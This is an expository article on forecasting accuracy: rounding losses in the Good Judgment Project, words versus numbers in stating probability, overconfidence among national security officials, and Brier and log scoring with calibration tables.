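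For most forecasters, then, nearly all of the benefit comes from having seven well-defined categories instead of two or three. An organisation whose analysts write "we judge" could get most of that benefit by enforcing a lexicon, without publishing percentages. US intelligence agencies are one example. Their 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election included a lexicon with seven categories, but its key judgements used none of the lexicon's words and relied on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence" instead.

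Better forecasters lost more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded. With rounding to two categories, untrained people who worked alone lost 15% on average, and trained people who worked in teams lost 49%. On the official scale, the same two groups lost only 0.5% and 0.8%. Superforecasters lost far more than either group on every scale.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, a book chapter by the same five authors, call seven-point scales "simply too coarse". That verdict fits the superforecasters better than anyone else, and the chapter itself describes the other groups' losses as "not large". (It also gives the superforecasters' mean loss with seven equal categories as 10.4%, apparently a misprint for 40.4%.)

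### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

The superforecasters' mean loss of 562% is an average of the percentage changes in Brier score on each question, and a small change in a score near zero is a huge percentage. Their average score can't have risen by 562%, because it would have had to go from 0.093 to 0.62. Rounding to two categories turns every forecast into 25% or 75%, so even someone who is on the wrong side every time scores only 0.75² = 0.5625.

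Suppose a forecaster gives a 2% chance to each of 50 events, and this is well founded, so that one of them happens. With seven equal categories, the lowest runs from 0% to 14.3% and has a midpoint of 7.1%. Her expected score rises from

0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196

to

0.0196 + (0.071 − 0.02)² = 0.0222

which is a loss of about 13%. If she rounded a well-founded 45% to 50%, her expected score would rise from 0.2475 to 0.2500. The absolute loss is almost the same, at about 0.0025, but it is only 1% of the original score. The percentage is larger for the 2% forecast because there was so little error to begin with.

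Calculating a percentage for each question, as Friedman and colleagues did, exaggerates the contrast further.

| Outcome | Score at 2% | Score at 7.1% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event does not happen (49 questions) | 0.0004 | 0.0051 | about +1,180% |
| Event happens (1 question) | 0.9604 | 0.8622 | −10% |
| Average over all 50 questions | 0.0196 | 0.0222 | +13% |

The mean of the 50 percentage changes is about 1,150%, although her average score rose by only 13%. The median has the same problem, because on the median question nothing happened and the loss was 1,180%.

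Actual questions are less extreme than this, since each question's score is an average over many people who disagreed, but the same pattern appears in the tournament data. In the 2015 draft, Friedman and colleagues separately analyzed "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed. Rounding the superforecasters' lay-ups to two categories produced a mean loss of 80,756%. The team left out four questions on which every such forecast was 0%, because the percentage loss was infinite.

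Removing the lay-ups lowered the superforecasters' mean loss from 38% to 22% with seven equal categories. On forecasts made more than 83 days ahead, the mean loss was 10% with those categories and only 1.3% on the official scale. These long-range figures are probably a better guide than the published table to what superforecasters lose on hard questions.

The exaggeration affects the size of the losses more than the conclusion that they exist. The draft's significance tests on the means compared the scores, not the percentages, and still found that the official scale made every group less accurate. A small change in the Brier score can also matter a lot to a decision. An insurer who took a 2% risk to be 7.1% would charge more than three times as much as it should. The official scale mostly avoids this problem because it has a separate category for the lowest probabilities. It would turn the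 2% into about 3%, raising the expected score only from 0.0196 to 0.0197.

### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Precision would be of little use on the questions people argue about if it helped only with near-certain forecasts, so Friedman and colleagues calculated losses separately for forecasts in each of the seven equal categories. Each figure in the table applies to both ends of the scale, because a 10% chance that something will happen is a 90% chance that it won't.

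| Original forecast | All forecasters: mean | All forecasters: median | Superforecasters: mean | Superforecasters: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |

Rounding made forecasts slightly worse even in the middle of the scale. For forecasters as a whole, however, rounding the most extreme forecasts slightly improved the median score (the −0.5% in the bottom row). Under the log score, which penalizes misplaced certainty more severely, the median improvement was 7.5%.

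Overconfidence probably explains why rounding can improve a forecaster's score. Suppose someone gives 14 events a 0% chance and one of them happens. Her Brier score is 1/14, or 0.071. If a coarse scale turns every 0% into 7.1%, her score improves to 0.066, because 7.1% is how often such events happen. Overconfident forecasters can therefore benefit from a scale that excludes extreme probabilities. The superforecasters' extreme forecasts were right often enough that the same rounding made their scores much worse.

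The draft has a similar breakdown for the official scale, where rounding forecasts between 5% and 20% to the middle of that range improved scores by 20% on average and by 8% for superforecasters. Scores for forecasts between 20% and 45% got worse, by 3% on average and by 10% for superforecasters. The overall loss on the official scale is therefore small partly because gains in some ranges offset losses in others.

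### How many categories forecasters can use

To find out how finely each person could distinguish probabilities, Friedman and colleagues rounded that person's forecasts to two equal categories, then three, and so on. They stopped when they could no longer detect a loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster, that took 11.3 categories. In the draft, the average for forecasters in general was 3.8.

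The average superforecaster could therefore have used all 11 phrases in the lexicon that Kent and Foster abandoned as too fine. Its replacement had five categories, which was more than the average volunteer would have needed.

Pooling people's forecasts reveals finer distinctions, because small losses are easier to detect in a larger sample. When the team analysed whole questions instead of individuals, the average number of usable categories was 6.1, and on 42% of questions it was more than seven. Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (quoted in Econlib, 2015) reports that superforecasters lost accuracy even when their forecasts were rounded to the nearest 5%, whereas regular forecasters lost little from rounding to the nearest 20%. This is consistent with the average of 11.3, because that figure depends on what a test can detect in one person's record.

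Friedman and colleagues then looked for factors that predicted how many categories a forecaster could usefully distinguish. Forecasters whose Brier scores were one standard deviation better than average could use about 1.7 more categories, and those who had answered more questions than average by one standard deviation could use about 1.1 more. An hour of training in probability added about 0.7, and working in a team added about 0.5. The project had assigned training and teamwork at random, which is good evidence that they caused these gains. Superforecasters could use about six more categories than these factors predicted.

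Numeracy and education made almost no difference to how much accuracy forecasters lost by rounding once the analysis took forecasting skill into account, and neither did several tests of reasoning and thinking style. Kent's "poets" therefore can't justify avoiding numbers by saying that only mathematicians can use them well. But most of the volunteers were well educated, and all of them had chosen to spend their free time assigning probabilities to events, so the result may not extend to people who find percentages confusing.

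The effect of practice is uncertain. Someone who answers more questions gives the test more data, so it can detect smaller losses even if her judgement has not improved. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations.

People who make extreme forecasts also tend to do better on this test, whether or not those forecasts are justified, because it ranks the changes in score by size without accounting for how much they differ. For the overconfident forecaster who said 0% to 14 events, rounding makes 13 forecasts slightly worse and one much better, which improves her average score. The test would still count this as a loss and overstate how many categories she can usefully distinguish. Superforecasters' extreme forecasts were mostly justified, so their advantage is real, but 11.3 is a rough figure.

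Some forecasters reject rounding as a test of precision. A LessWrong post, *precision of sets of forecasts*, points out that in small data sets the score can jump up and down as the rounding gets coarser, and that rounding improves forecasts that are worse than chance. A reader replied that the result may depend on the scoring rule, and doubted that a forecaster has a single level of precision. That doubt is reasonable, because equal-width categories treat a move from 50% to 53% as the same size as a move from 1% to 4%. The first barely changes the odds, while the second makes the event four times as likely.

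### From rounded numbers to real words

Everyone in the tournament forecast in numbers, which the researchers later converted into words. Friedman and colleagues argue that this is a fair substitute for forecasts made in words, because an analyst who follows a lexicon must have a rough number in mind before she can choose a word. They add that verbal forecasts would be hard to score, since nobody can know whether "high confidence" meant 70% or 90%.

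Their argument holds for analysts who use the lexicon as its designers intended, but it does not show that people told to use words would reach the same judgements as people told to use numbers. Having to choose between 60% and 70% might make an analyst think harder or make her overconfident. An analyst who raises her estimate from 30% to 32% after a minor piece of news has no reason to change the word "unlikely" in her report, and she may forget several such revisions before they would together justify a different word. Only an experiment that assigns people to use words or numbers can measure these effects.

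The small loss from rounding to the official scale also assumes that readers interpret each word as the scale defines it. Misreadings can reduce accuracy far more. Suppose an analyst has a well-founded belief of 70% and writes "likely". A reader who knows the US scale takes this to mean 67.5%, the midpoint of the range, and the expected Brier score rises from 0.2100 to 0.2106. If the reader instead takes the word to mean about 50%, as was typical in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, the expected score rises to 0.25, an increase more than sixty times as large.

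The forecasts also differed from much of what analysts do. On average, people made them 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't directly show how much accuracy rounding loses in forecasts several years ahead. In the draft, the losses shrank as the horizon lengthened, and precision may be worth even less on questions about the next decade. The tournament also had no questions about the present, such as whether a country already has a secret weapons programme. Friedman and colleagues expect people to make finer distinctions on such questions, because these don't also require guessing what will change, but had no data to test this.

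The volunteers were not a representative sample of foreign policy analysts, so analysts could lose more or less accuracy by rounding than the volunteers did. Professionals receive more training and make more judgements, which might increase the number of categories they can use. But they may also have reasons to avoid a definite forecast, such as fear of blame, that volunteers on a website lack.

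Even a gain in accuracy will often leave a decision unchanged. A commander who would approve a raid at 60% would usually approve it at 65%. Friedman and colleagues accept this but point out that governments make such decisions many times, and nobody knows in advance which ones will depend on a few percentage points. Stating numbers also takes little effort compared with the reorganisations that governments have imposed on their intelligence agencies.

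The tournament's organisers worded every question so that judges could later settle the answer. Intelligence reports often lack that clarity. In a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 2,897 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, a third described the predicted outcome too vaguely to score, with or without a percentage.

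## Whether people judge and decide better with numbers

The Good Judgment Project collected only numerical forecasts, so its data cannot show whether people judge better in words. Psychologists have tested this since the 1980s by comparing answers in words with answers in numbers.

### Zimmer's case for words

The German psychologist Alf Zimmer argued in 1983 and 1984 that people reason better about uncertainty in words than in numbers. People had been talking about what was likely long before mathematicians developed probability theory in the seventeenth century. Zimmer doubted that calculating with probabilities had become automatic since then. In passages that Wallsten and Budescu quote, he suggests that people make predictions in much the same way as they argue. He thought that producing a number therefore takes extra mental effort, which leaves more room for bias.

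*The Estimation of Subjective Probabilities via Categorical Judgments of Uncertainty*, a paper by Zimmer from the mid-1980s, reports that people answered a standard probability puzzle more accurately in words than in numbers. Suppose one bin contains 70% red balls and 30% blue ones, and another contains the reverse. Someone picks a bin at random, draws five balls, putting each one back, and gets four reds and a blue. Each red ball multiplies the odds that this is the mostly red bin by 7/3, and each blue ball divides them by 7/3, so the odds go from even to (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. Earlier researchers had found that people who answer such puzzles in numbers tend to stop well short of the correct figure. Zimmer's participants did only slightly better than this in numbers, but they came close to the correct figures in words. He converted their words into probabilities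 by finding out how each person used them to describe patterns of dots.

He also asked 24 bank clerks who dealt in foreign exchange to predict the dollar's rate against the Deutschmark four weeks ahead. Half answered in words, as they would to a client, and half gave a percentage change. The clerks who used words were more accurate and more consistent. They also considered a wider range of evidence, such as the stability of the German government as well as economic growth, while the others considered only things that people usually express in figures.

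The experiment asked the clerks in the numerical group how far the rate would move, not how likely that was, so it did not test explicit probabilities. The verbal group's greater accuracy could also have been luck, since each group had twelve people and apparently only one four-week period to forecast. If asking for a number does narrow what people think about, that would be a serious drawback. Wallsten and Budescu thought the idea about evidence deserved a follow-up but had no further test of it to report.

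### The same people in both modes

Better-controlled experiments did not reproduce the advantage for words. In 1990 Amnon Rapoport and his colleagues repeated the two-bin puzzle, but had each person answer in words in one session and in numbers in another. They paid people according to their answers, to encourage care. Participants could use any words they liked, and the researchers measured a membership function for each of the 14 to 16 phrases each person used most. According to Wallsten and Budescu, the results were complicated, but people reasoned about equally well with words and with numbers.

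Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) did the same for general knowledge. Participants judged statements about geography, population and history, half true and half false. They again used their own vocabularies, and gave verbal and numerical judgments in separate sessions. Their accuracy scores were virtually identical with words and numbers under each of three payment schemes. In both modes, the probabilities they gave to a statement and its opposite added up to about 100%, as they should.

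People did use the middle of the scale more often when they answered in numbers than in words, and they were more overconfident in words. Zimmer had reported more overconfidence in numbers, from a study in which soldiers answered questions on political science.

The two differences may have the same cause. Someone with a vague feeling that a statement is true can call it "fairly likely" in words, but in numbers she may answer 50%, which she can defend whether the statement turns out to be true or false. Wallsten and colleagues left out the middle category when they measured overconfidence, so her weak opinion would count against her only if she expressed it in words. People answering in numbers may therefore have been more overconfident than they appeared. Either way, the difference had little effect on their accuracy.

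These experiments were unusually fair to forecasts made in words, because the researchers scored each phrase by what it meant to the person who used it. A colleague reading "fairly likely" in a report would not know what the writer meant by it.

### Random assignment to words or numbers

In a larger experiment, people who answered in words did modestly better than those who used numbers. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, put 35 questions about world affairs to 208 national security officials and 1,561 people recruited online. Thirty questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned each person to answer in percentages or with one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certainly". They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could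 not choose them to suit the results.

To compare the two groups, the researchers had to turn the phrases into numbers. They divided the probability scale into seven equal ranges, one for each phrase, so "remote" covered 0–14%. For each question, they averaged the numerical answers within each range and used that average as the forecast of everyone who had chosen the matching phrase or a number in that range. This removed any benefit from precise answers, although that benefit is small for most people. They then repeated the comparison using other numerical interpretations of the phrases.

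| How the phrases were converted | Officials: how much worse the Brier score was with numbers | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Average numerical answer in the phrase's range | 14% | 11% |
| Midpoint of the phrase's range | 11% | 10% |
| Ranges on the official US scale | 8% | 5% |
| Ordinary meanings found in earlier surveys | 6% | 4% |

People who answered in numbers did worse every time, because their answers were more extreme. The officials' answers averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when given in numbers and 19 points when given in words. Perhaps someone who is fairly sure starts at 100% and comes down to 90% or 95%, but when using words would readily choose "very likely", which also covers much lower probabilities.

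More than half of the gap disappeared when the researchers gave the phrases their ordinary meanings, which people may have used instead of the official ranges. Someone who says "remote" only when she means 2% will choose it less often than the scale's designers intended, so her answers will look cautious even if her beliefs are not. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser mention this possibility and leave open whether numbers changed how people thought or only how they used the scale. The verbal group also had just seven options, while the numerical group could give any percentage. A third group choosing from seven numbers would have shown whether the words themselves made people more cautious.

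The people who scored worst accounted for much of the gap. Among those who scored better than the median, the researchers found no significant difference between words and numbers, which they take as a sign that effort or training would reduce the problem. They may be right, but comparing only people with good scores shrinks almost any difference in scores, so the result is weak evidence that the format doesn't affect skilled forecasters.

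The result conflicts with the 1993 experiment, in which people were more overconfident when using words than when using numbers. Participants in 1993 chose their own phrases, and the researchers knew what each person meant by them. In 2017 everyone had to use the same seven phrases. Using a fixed list is closer to how intelligence agencies work, but makes it harder to tell what people believed.

### Nearly two thousand officials

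Jeffrey Friedman later collected the largest public set of probability estimates by national security officials. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports 63,130 assessments by 1,894 officials from more than forty NATO member and partner countries. They were studying at military colleges in Canada, Norway and the United States or at NATO's own college. About three-quarters were serving officers, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. Between 2015 and 2023, each official assessed 30 to 40 statements, estimating the chance that each was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The 2015 class at the US National War College also took part in the experiment with Lerner and Zeckhauser, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

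The officials were severely overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time (58% according to the article's introduction). Statements they put at 95% were true 62% of the time, compared with about 85% for volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, who were answering different questions. Even when the officials said 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

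Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of those who answered in numbers did worse than 0.25, the score they would have got by saying 50% to everything. A calculation for the 90% answers shows how this happened. If 57% of the statements are true, the average score is

0.57 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.43 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.354

If the officials had answered 57% every time, they would have scored 0.245, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. They did have some knowledge, since the statements they put at 10% were true 32% of the time, well below the 57% for all statements. But their overconfidence hurt their scores more than their knowledge helped. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have scored better if they had moved every answer closer to 50%.

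The officials were also too ready to believe the statements they were given. When they put the chance that a statement was true at 90%, they were off by 33 percentage points, but when they put it at 10%, they were off by only 22. To check that this did not come from the wording of particular questions, Friedman wrote 280 of them in two opposite versions. For example, some officials estimated the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. They added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the pairs. An analyst can guard against this by estimating the chances of several competing explanations together, so that they have to add up to 100%.

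The survey measured quick impressions. Officials spent much less effort on each question than they would on a real decision, and they could not consult colleagues or look anything up. A set of questions with many surprising answers would make almost anyone look overconfident, although Friedman found overconfidence in virtually every subset of questions he tried. Forecasts in finished intelligence reports can instead be underconfident. Friedman cites David Mandel and Alan Barnes, who found this in a set of 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit.

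### Why 57% and 68% are not comparable

In four rounds of the survey, Friedman asked a random subset of officials to answer with the seven phrases instead of percentages, which produced 13,480 verbal answers. Statements that officials called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time, compared with 57% for statements rated at 90%. This difference does not by itself show that officials judged better in words.

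But "almost certain" was the top category on the scale and covered everything from about 86% to 100%, so officials who thought a statement was 88% or 99% likely to be true would both have chosen it. It should therefore be compared with all the numerical answers in that range, and the higher ones were right more often than the 90% answers. The 95% answers, for example, were right 62% of the time. The combined figure for the whole range would depend on how many officials gave each answer, so it could be well above 57%.

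The 68% also does not show how overconfident the officials were, because it is unclear what probability they meant by "almost certain". The gap would be 18 percentage points if they meant 86%, and 32 if they meant 100%. For answers of "90%", the gap is clearly 33 points. The verbal answers also came from only some rounds of the survey, and the questions changed between rounds.

Friedman concludes that the choice between words and numbers had no meaningful effect on his main findings. Officials were clearly overconfident with both, and they were as ready to believe statements when they used words as when they used numbers. Statements they called "remote" were true only 12% of the time, while those they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. But officials may not have been equally overconfident with both, and Friedman's earlier experiment with Lerner and Zeckhauser suggests that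 numbers made the problem somewhat worse.

### Two minutes of training

Overconfidence was easy to reduce. At the start of the survey, Friedman gave 689 randomly chosen officials information about how earlier groups had done, including a graph of their calibration and an explanation that nearly all of them would have scored better with less certainty. The officials spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who did not see it.

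Friedman estimates that greater caution explains 91% of the difference in scores between the two groups, though the margin of error is wide. The trained group's answers were on average 23 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 28 points for the other group. The two-minute training taught the officials nothing new about defence budgets or terrorism, and on average they still did worse than if they had always answered 50%. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows whether the effect lasted.

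Friedman could give this warning only because he had scored earlier officials' answers, and answers chosen from a fixed list of phrases can also be scored. Both groups in the training experiment were asked for their judgements in the same way, and the improvement in scores came from the information about past errors.

### Acting on someone else's forecast

The early experiments also found little difference between words and numbers when people had to act on a forecast. In 1988 David Budescu, Shalom Weinberg and Thomas Wallsten had people bid for lotteries in which they could win or lose money. The chances appeared as numbers, as pictures or in words the participants had supplied. With numbers, people won 1.2% more and lost 4.7% less on average, but their bids were almost the same in all three formats. Wallsten and Budescu report that in a later version, where one person described the chances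 and another placed the bids, average bids and expected winnings did not depend on the format.

Ido Erev and Brent Cohen ran a more realistic experiment in 1990. They asked sports journalists to forecast events in basketball games, such as whether one player would score more points than another. Students then ranked gambles on these events, knowing only the forecasts and the prizes. The students did much better than chance, and did equally well whether the forecasts were in words or numbers.

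This is surprising, given how differently people interpret the same phrase. Wallsten and Budescu's explanation is that people who have to act settle on a single probability near the centre of what the phrase means to them. Some go too high and others too low, so the errors roughly cancel out over many decisions. But decisions did vary more when the forecasts were in words, and a patient whose doctor misreads "likely" isn't helped by errors cancelling out across other decisions.

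A 1994 experiment by Claudia González-Vallejo, Erev and Wallsten found another difference that the averages had hidden. Participants ranked gambles in which the larger prizes were less likely. They tended to favour the larger prizes when the chances were given in words, and the likelier prizes when the chances were given in numbers. People seem to give more weight to whichever piece of information is more precise.

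This did not affect the average result because the experimenters used equal numbers of sets in which the larger prize was the better bet and sets in which the likelier prize was. In a made-up example of the first kind, a 40% chance of £10 is worth £4 on average, while a 60% chance of £5 is worth £3. In one of the second kind, a 30% chance of £10 is worth £3, while a 70% chance of £6 is worth £4.20. The two tendencies therefore did equally well overall. People would have done better with numbers in a field where the larger prizes are usually poor bets, and better with words in a field where they are usually good bets.

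Numbers had an advantage when there were more possible outcomes. In an experiment by Chen-Jung Tsao and Wallsten, people used another person's forecast to estimate how often an event would happen in 100 tries. Words and numbers worked equally well with two possible outcomes, but with four, estimates based on words were less accurate than those based on numbers. Most of the lottery experiments had only two outcomes, while many real decisions involve more.

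### Newer experiments on decisions

More recent work is less favourable to words. Dhami and Mandel, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers* (2022), review the evidence and recommend precise numbers for decisions with serious consequences. They cite the arithmetic mistakes that Mandel and colleagues found when people worked with words. They also note that decisions can be swayed by whether a phrase draws attention to the chance that an event will happen or the chance that it won't. In one experiment, people took more precautions against a climate-related event after reading a phrase such as "a small probability" than after reading one such as "unlikely". They also took more precautions that turned out to be unnecessary.

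Dhami and Mandel's case for numbers is strongest for single figures rather than ranges. Some people treat the top or bottom of a range as the most likely value. In one study they describe, nearly half of the participants who saw a range put off their decision to wait for more information, although they stood to lose by waiting and already had a best estimate.

In *Words or Numbers? How Framing Uncertainties Affects Risk Assessment and Decision-Making*, Bodenberger and Thommes (2025) found that words can lower the value people put on a gamble even when they understand the words as intended. They gave 200 people in Britain a series of lottery tickets that would pay either £2 or nothing. Some people saw the chance of winning as a percentage, and others saw it as a phrase from the IPCC's climate reports. Each person then named the lowest price at which they would sell each ticket. A computer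 made a random offer, and the person sold the ticket at that offer if it was above their price. People had good reason to be honest, because naming a price above or below what the ticket was worth to them could only hurt them.

Among people who took the phrase to mean roughly the intended figure, those who read "likely" asked for about 23p less than those who read "75%", and those who read "about as likely as not" asked for about 14p less than those who read "50%". Bodenberger and Thommes attribute this to ambiguity aversion, a preference for known odds over unknown ones. A reader who takes "likely" to mean 75% still can't be sure she has read it correctly.

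The evidence is modest. Only 51 people saw numbers, and the researchers found no reliable difference for chances of 1%, 25% or 99%. The higher prices were also not clearly better. Before the researchers excluded people who had read the phrases differently, those who saw "75%" asked for an average of 154p for a ticket worth 150p on average, and those who saw "likely" asked for 140p. But for the 50% ticket, worth 100p, the people who saw words were closer, asking for 109p, while those who saw numbers asked for 120p.

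Stating a probability as a number makes the odds clear, but does not by itself improve people's judgement. For the ticket with the lowest chance, the format made almost no difference and both groups did badly. On average, people who read "exceptionally unlikely" asked for 76p and people who read "1%" asked for 75p, although a 1% chance of winning £2 is worth 2p. The people who read "1%" knew the exact probability, had passed a test of whether they understood the procedure, and stood to gain real money.

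## How stated probabilities are checked and improved

To improve, a forecaster has to find out what she is getting wrong, and a single outcome can easily mislead her. In September 2011 the Good Judgment Project asked its volunteers whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, roughly the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, report that trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, with Brier scores of 0.72 and 0.66, where lower is better. (On Brier's original scale, which the project used, the scores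 are 1.44 and 1.31.) Over the whole tournament, however, the trained teams forecast clearly better.

Suppose two colleagues disagree about how likely an event is, one saying 80% and the other 60%. If it happens, the evidence favours the first by 80 to 60, or 4 to 3. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by 40 to 20, or 2 to 1. One result shouldn't convince anyone, but if they give the same two probabilities for each of 50 unrelated events and 40 of them happen, the evidence favours the first colleague by nearly 100 to 1.

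A third colleague, who says only that each event "could happen", can't be part of this comparison, because her statement is consistent with either outcome. In the talk *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock (2015) gives the example of the *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman, who warned in the 1990s that expanding NATO eastward could provoke a nationalist backlash in Russia. People take "could" and "might" to mean anything from about 10% to 85%, so Friedman's record is virtually impossible to assess. Much more is known about the record of Bill Flack, a retired irrigation specialist in Nebraska who became a superforecaster, because he made hundreds of scored forecasts for the Good Judgment Project. When the project invited well-known pundits to take part, more than 90% declined.

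### Reading a calibration table

Suppose a forecaster has made 100 forecasts, half at 80% and half at 20%, and now knows all the outcomes.

| She said | Forecasts | Events that happened | Actual frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 35 | 70% |
| 20% | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All | 100 | 45 | 45% |

Her Brier score is 0.19, and it splits into three parts:

base-rate variance = 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475

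miscalibration = ½ × (0.8 − 0.7)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.005

discrimination = ½ × (0.7 − 0.45)² + ½ × (0.2 − 0.45)² = 0.0625

Brier score = 0.2475 + 0.005 − 0.0625 = 0.19

She can do nothing about the base-rate variance, which is the score she would have received by saying 45% every time. The miscalibration is the amount by which her score would have fallen, to 0.185, if she had said 70% instead of 80%. She therefore has little to gain from adjusting her numbers. Most of her room for improvement is in discrimination, which has a maximum of 0.2475 that she would reach only by perfectly separating the events that happen from those that don't. Hers is about a quarter of that, and to raise it she has to learn more about the events, although some of them may be unpredictable.

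She should also hesitate before replacing her 80% with 70%. Even if her 80% forecasts are perfectly calibrated, 35 or fewer out of 50 will come true about 6% of the time. Luck alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster with this many forecasts an average miscalibration of 0.003. If she had made 200 forecasts at 80% and only 140 had come true, the probability of a result that bad by chance would be less than one in a thousand, and she could adjust with confidence.

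With enough forecasts, a calibration table can show which ones are miscalibrated. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project's first three years. People who were 95% sure of an outcome were right 90% of the time, but those who were 100% sure were right only 84% of the time. Mellers and colleagues had found that these 100% forecasts were right about 70% of the time in the first fifth of a question's life, compared with about 90% in the last fifth. A volunteer who saw this could stop claiming certainty months ahead without changing her late forecasts.

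### How the log score treats confident errors

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes fairly lightly. Its worst possible value is 1, and a forecaster who gives an event a 1% chance already scores 0.98 if it happens. The log score, with its sign reversed so that lower is better, has no upper limit. It is 2.3 for a forecaster who gave 10% to an event that happened, 4.6 for one who gave 1%, and infinite for one who gave 0%.

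The table shows how much this can matter for the forecaster with 100 forecasts. It gives the scores she would have had if she had given the first 50 events a probability other than 80%, and the scores of someone who knew only the base rate.

| Forecasts | Brier score | Log score (sign reversed) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on 50 events, 20% on 50 | 0.185 | 0.556 |
| 80% on 50 events, 20% on 50 | 0.190 | 0.570 |
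| 99% on 50 events, 20% on 50 | 0.227 | 0.944 |
| 45% on all 100 | 0.2475 | 0.688 |

If she had said 99%, she would still have beaten the base rate under the Brier score, but she would have done far worse under the log score than someone who knew nothing about the individual events.

The log score is also more sensitive to small errors at the ends of the scale. Under the Brier score, saying 3% when the real chance is 2% adds as much to the average loss as saying 51% when it is 50%. Under the log score, the first error adds about ten times as much as the second. This suits an insurer, who has to tell a 2% risk from a 3% one. MacKay notes that some people consider the infinite loss a defect, but that it matches what happens to a gambler who has staked everything on the wrong outcome. For an ordinary forecaster, the drawback is that one rash 0% can ruin a score built up over years. The main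 findings of Mellers and colleagues held under both scores.

### How many forecasts separate skill from luck

Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability p, and a rival always states a figure that is too high by d. Writing X for the outcome (1 or 0), the rival's Brier score on one question is worse by

(p + d − X)² − (p − X)² = d² + 2d(p − X)

The first term, d², is the cost of the rival's error. The second is luck. It averages zero, but when p is near 50% it typically adds or subtracts about d, which is much larger than d². Averaged over N independent questions, the luck shrinks to about d/√N while the cost stays at d². The better forecaster's expected lead is therefore twice the typical size of the luck when d² = 2d/√N, which gives

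N = 4/d²

That is 100 questions for a rival who is off by 20 percentage points, 400 for one off by 10 points (as in MacKay's example), and 1,600 for one off by 5 points. The numbers are smaller when most of the events are very likely or very unlikely, because less luck is involved. They are larger when the questions are related, since ten forecasts about the same war may all succeed or fail together.

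Nobody knows the true probabilities, so people have to compare forecasters with each other. MacKay's rule of thumb is that if two people's forecasts typically differ by about 10 percentage points, a gap of more than 0.02 in their average scores over 100 questions is unlikely to be luck. He won his department's forecasting tournament for the 2010 World Cup, which covered 64 matches, by 0.002, and concludes that he probably got lucky. The runner-up had copied probabilities from bookmakers' odds.

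Few analysts make 400 clear forecasts in a year, so a single person's record can remain ambiguous for a long time. Researchers can detect skill sooner in a large group by checking whether the people who did well in one period also do well in the next. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) applied this check to 743 Good Judgment Project volunteers, who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years, and found that skill was "surprisingly consistent over time".

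### Training, teams and top forecasters

The Good Judgment Project also tested ways to improve forecasts. In its first year, Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to receive no training, training in building scenarios or training in probability. The probability course took about 45 minutes and taught people to look up base rates, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of up to 25, where they could share news and criticise each other's reasoning. In the second year they repeated the most successful conditions with smaller teams and put the 60 best forecasters from the first year, the superforecasters, in five elite teams.

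The table shows average Brier scores, on the 0-to-1 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of the time a question was open. The percentages compare each group with untrained people who worked alone in the same year.

| Group | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.200 | 0.195 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.180 (10% better) | 0.180 (8% better) |
| Team, untrained | 0.165 (18% better) | 0.160 (18% better) |
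| Team, probability training | 0.150 (25% better) | 0.140 (28% better) |
| Superforecaster teams | – | 0.095 (51% better) |

Because assignment was random, the gains in the middle rows can be attributed to training and teamwork, though the effect of training was less consistent than the table suggests. In the second year, training had a clear effect overall, but when the researchers looked at the first, middle and last weeks separately, they could detect the effect only in the middle weeks. However, some of the "untrained" people in the second year had taken the scenario course in the first year, which probably made training look less useful than it was.

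Training and teamwork seem to have helped in different ways. Moore and colleagues compared how confident people were in the outcome they thought most likely with how often they were right. Untrained people working alone were overconfident by 4.3 percentage points, trained people working alone by 2.0, untrained teams by 2.8 and trained teams by 0.7. Training reduced overconfidence mainly by making people less confident, and raised the share of correct answers by less than a point. Teamwork raised that share by about two points.

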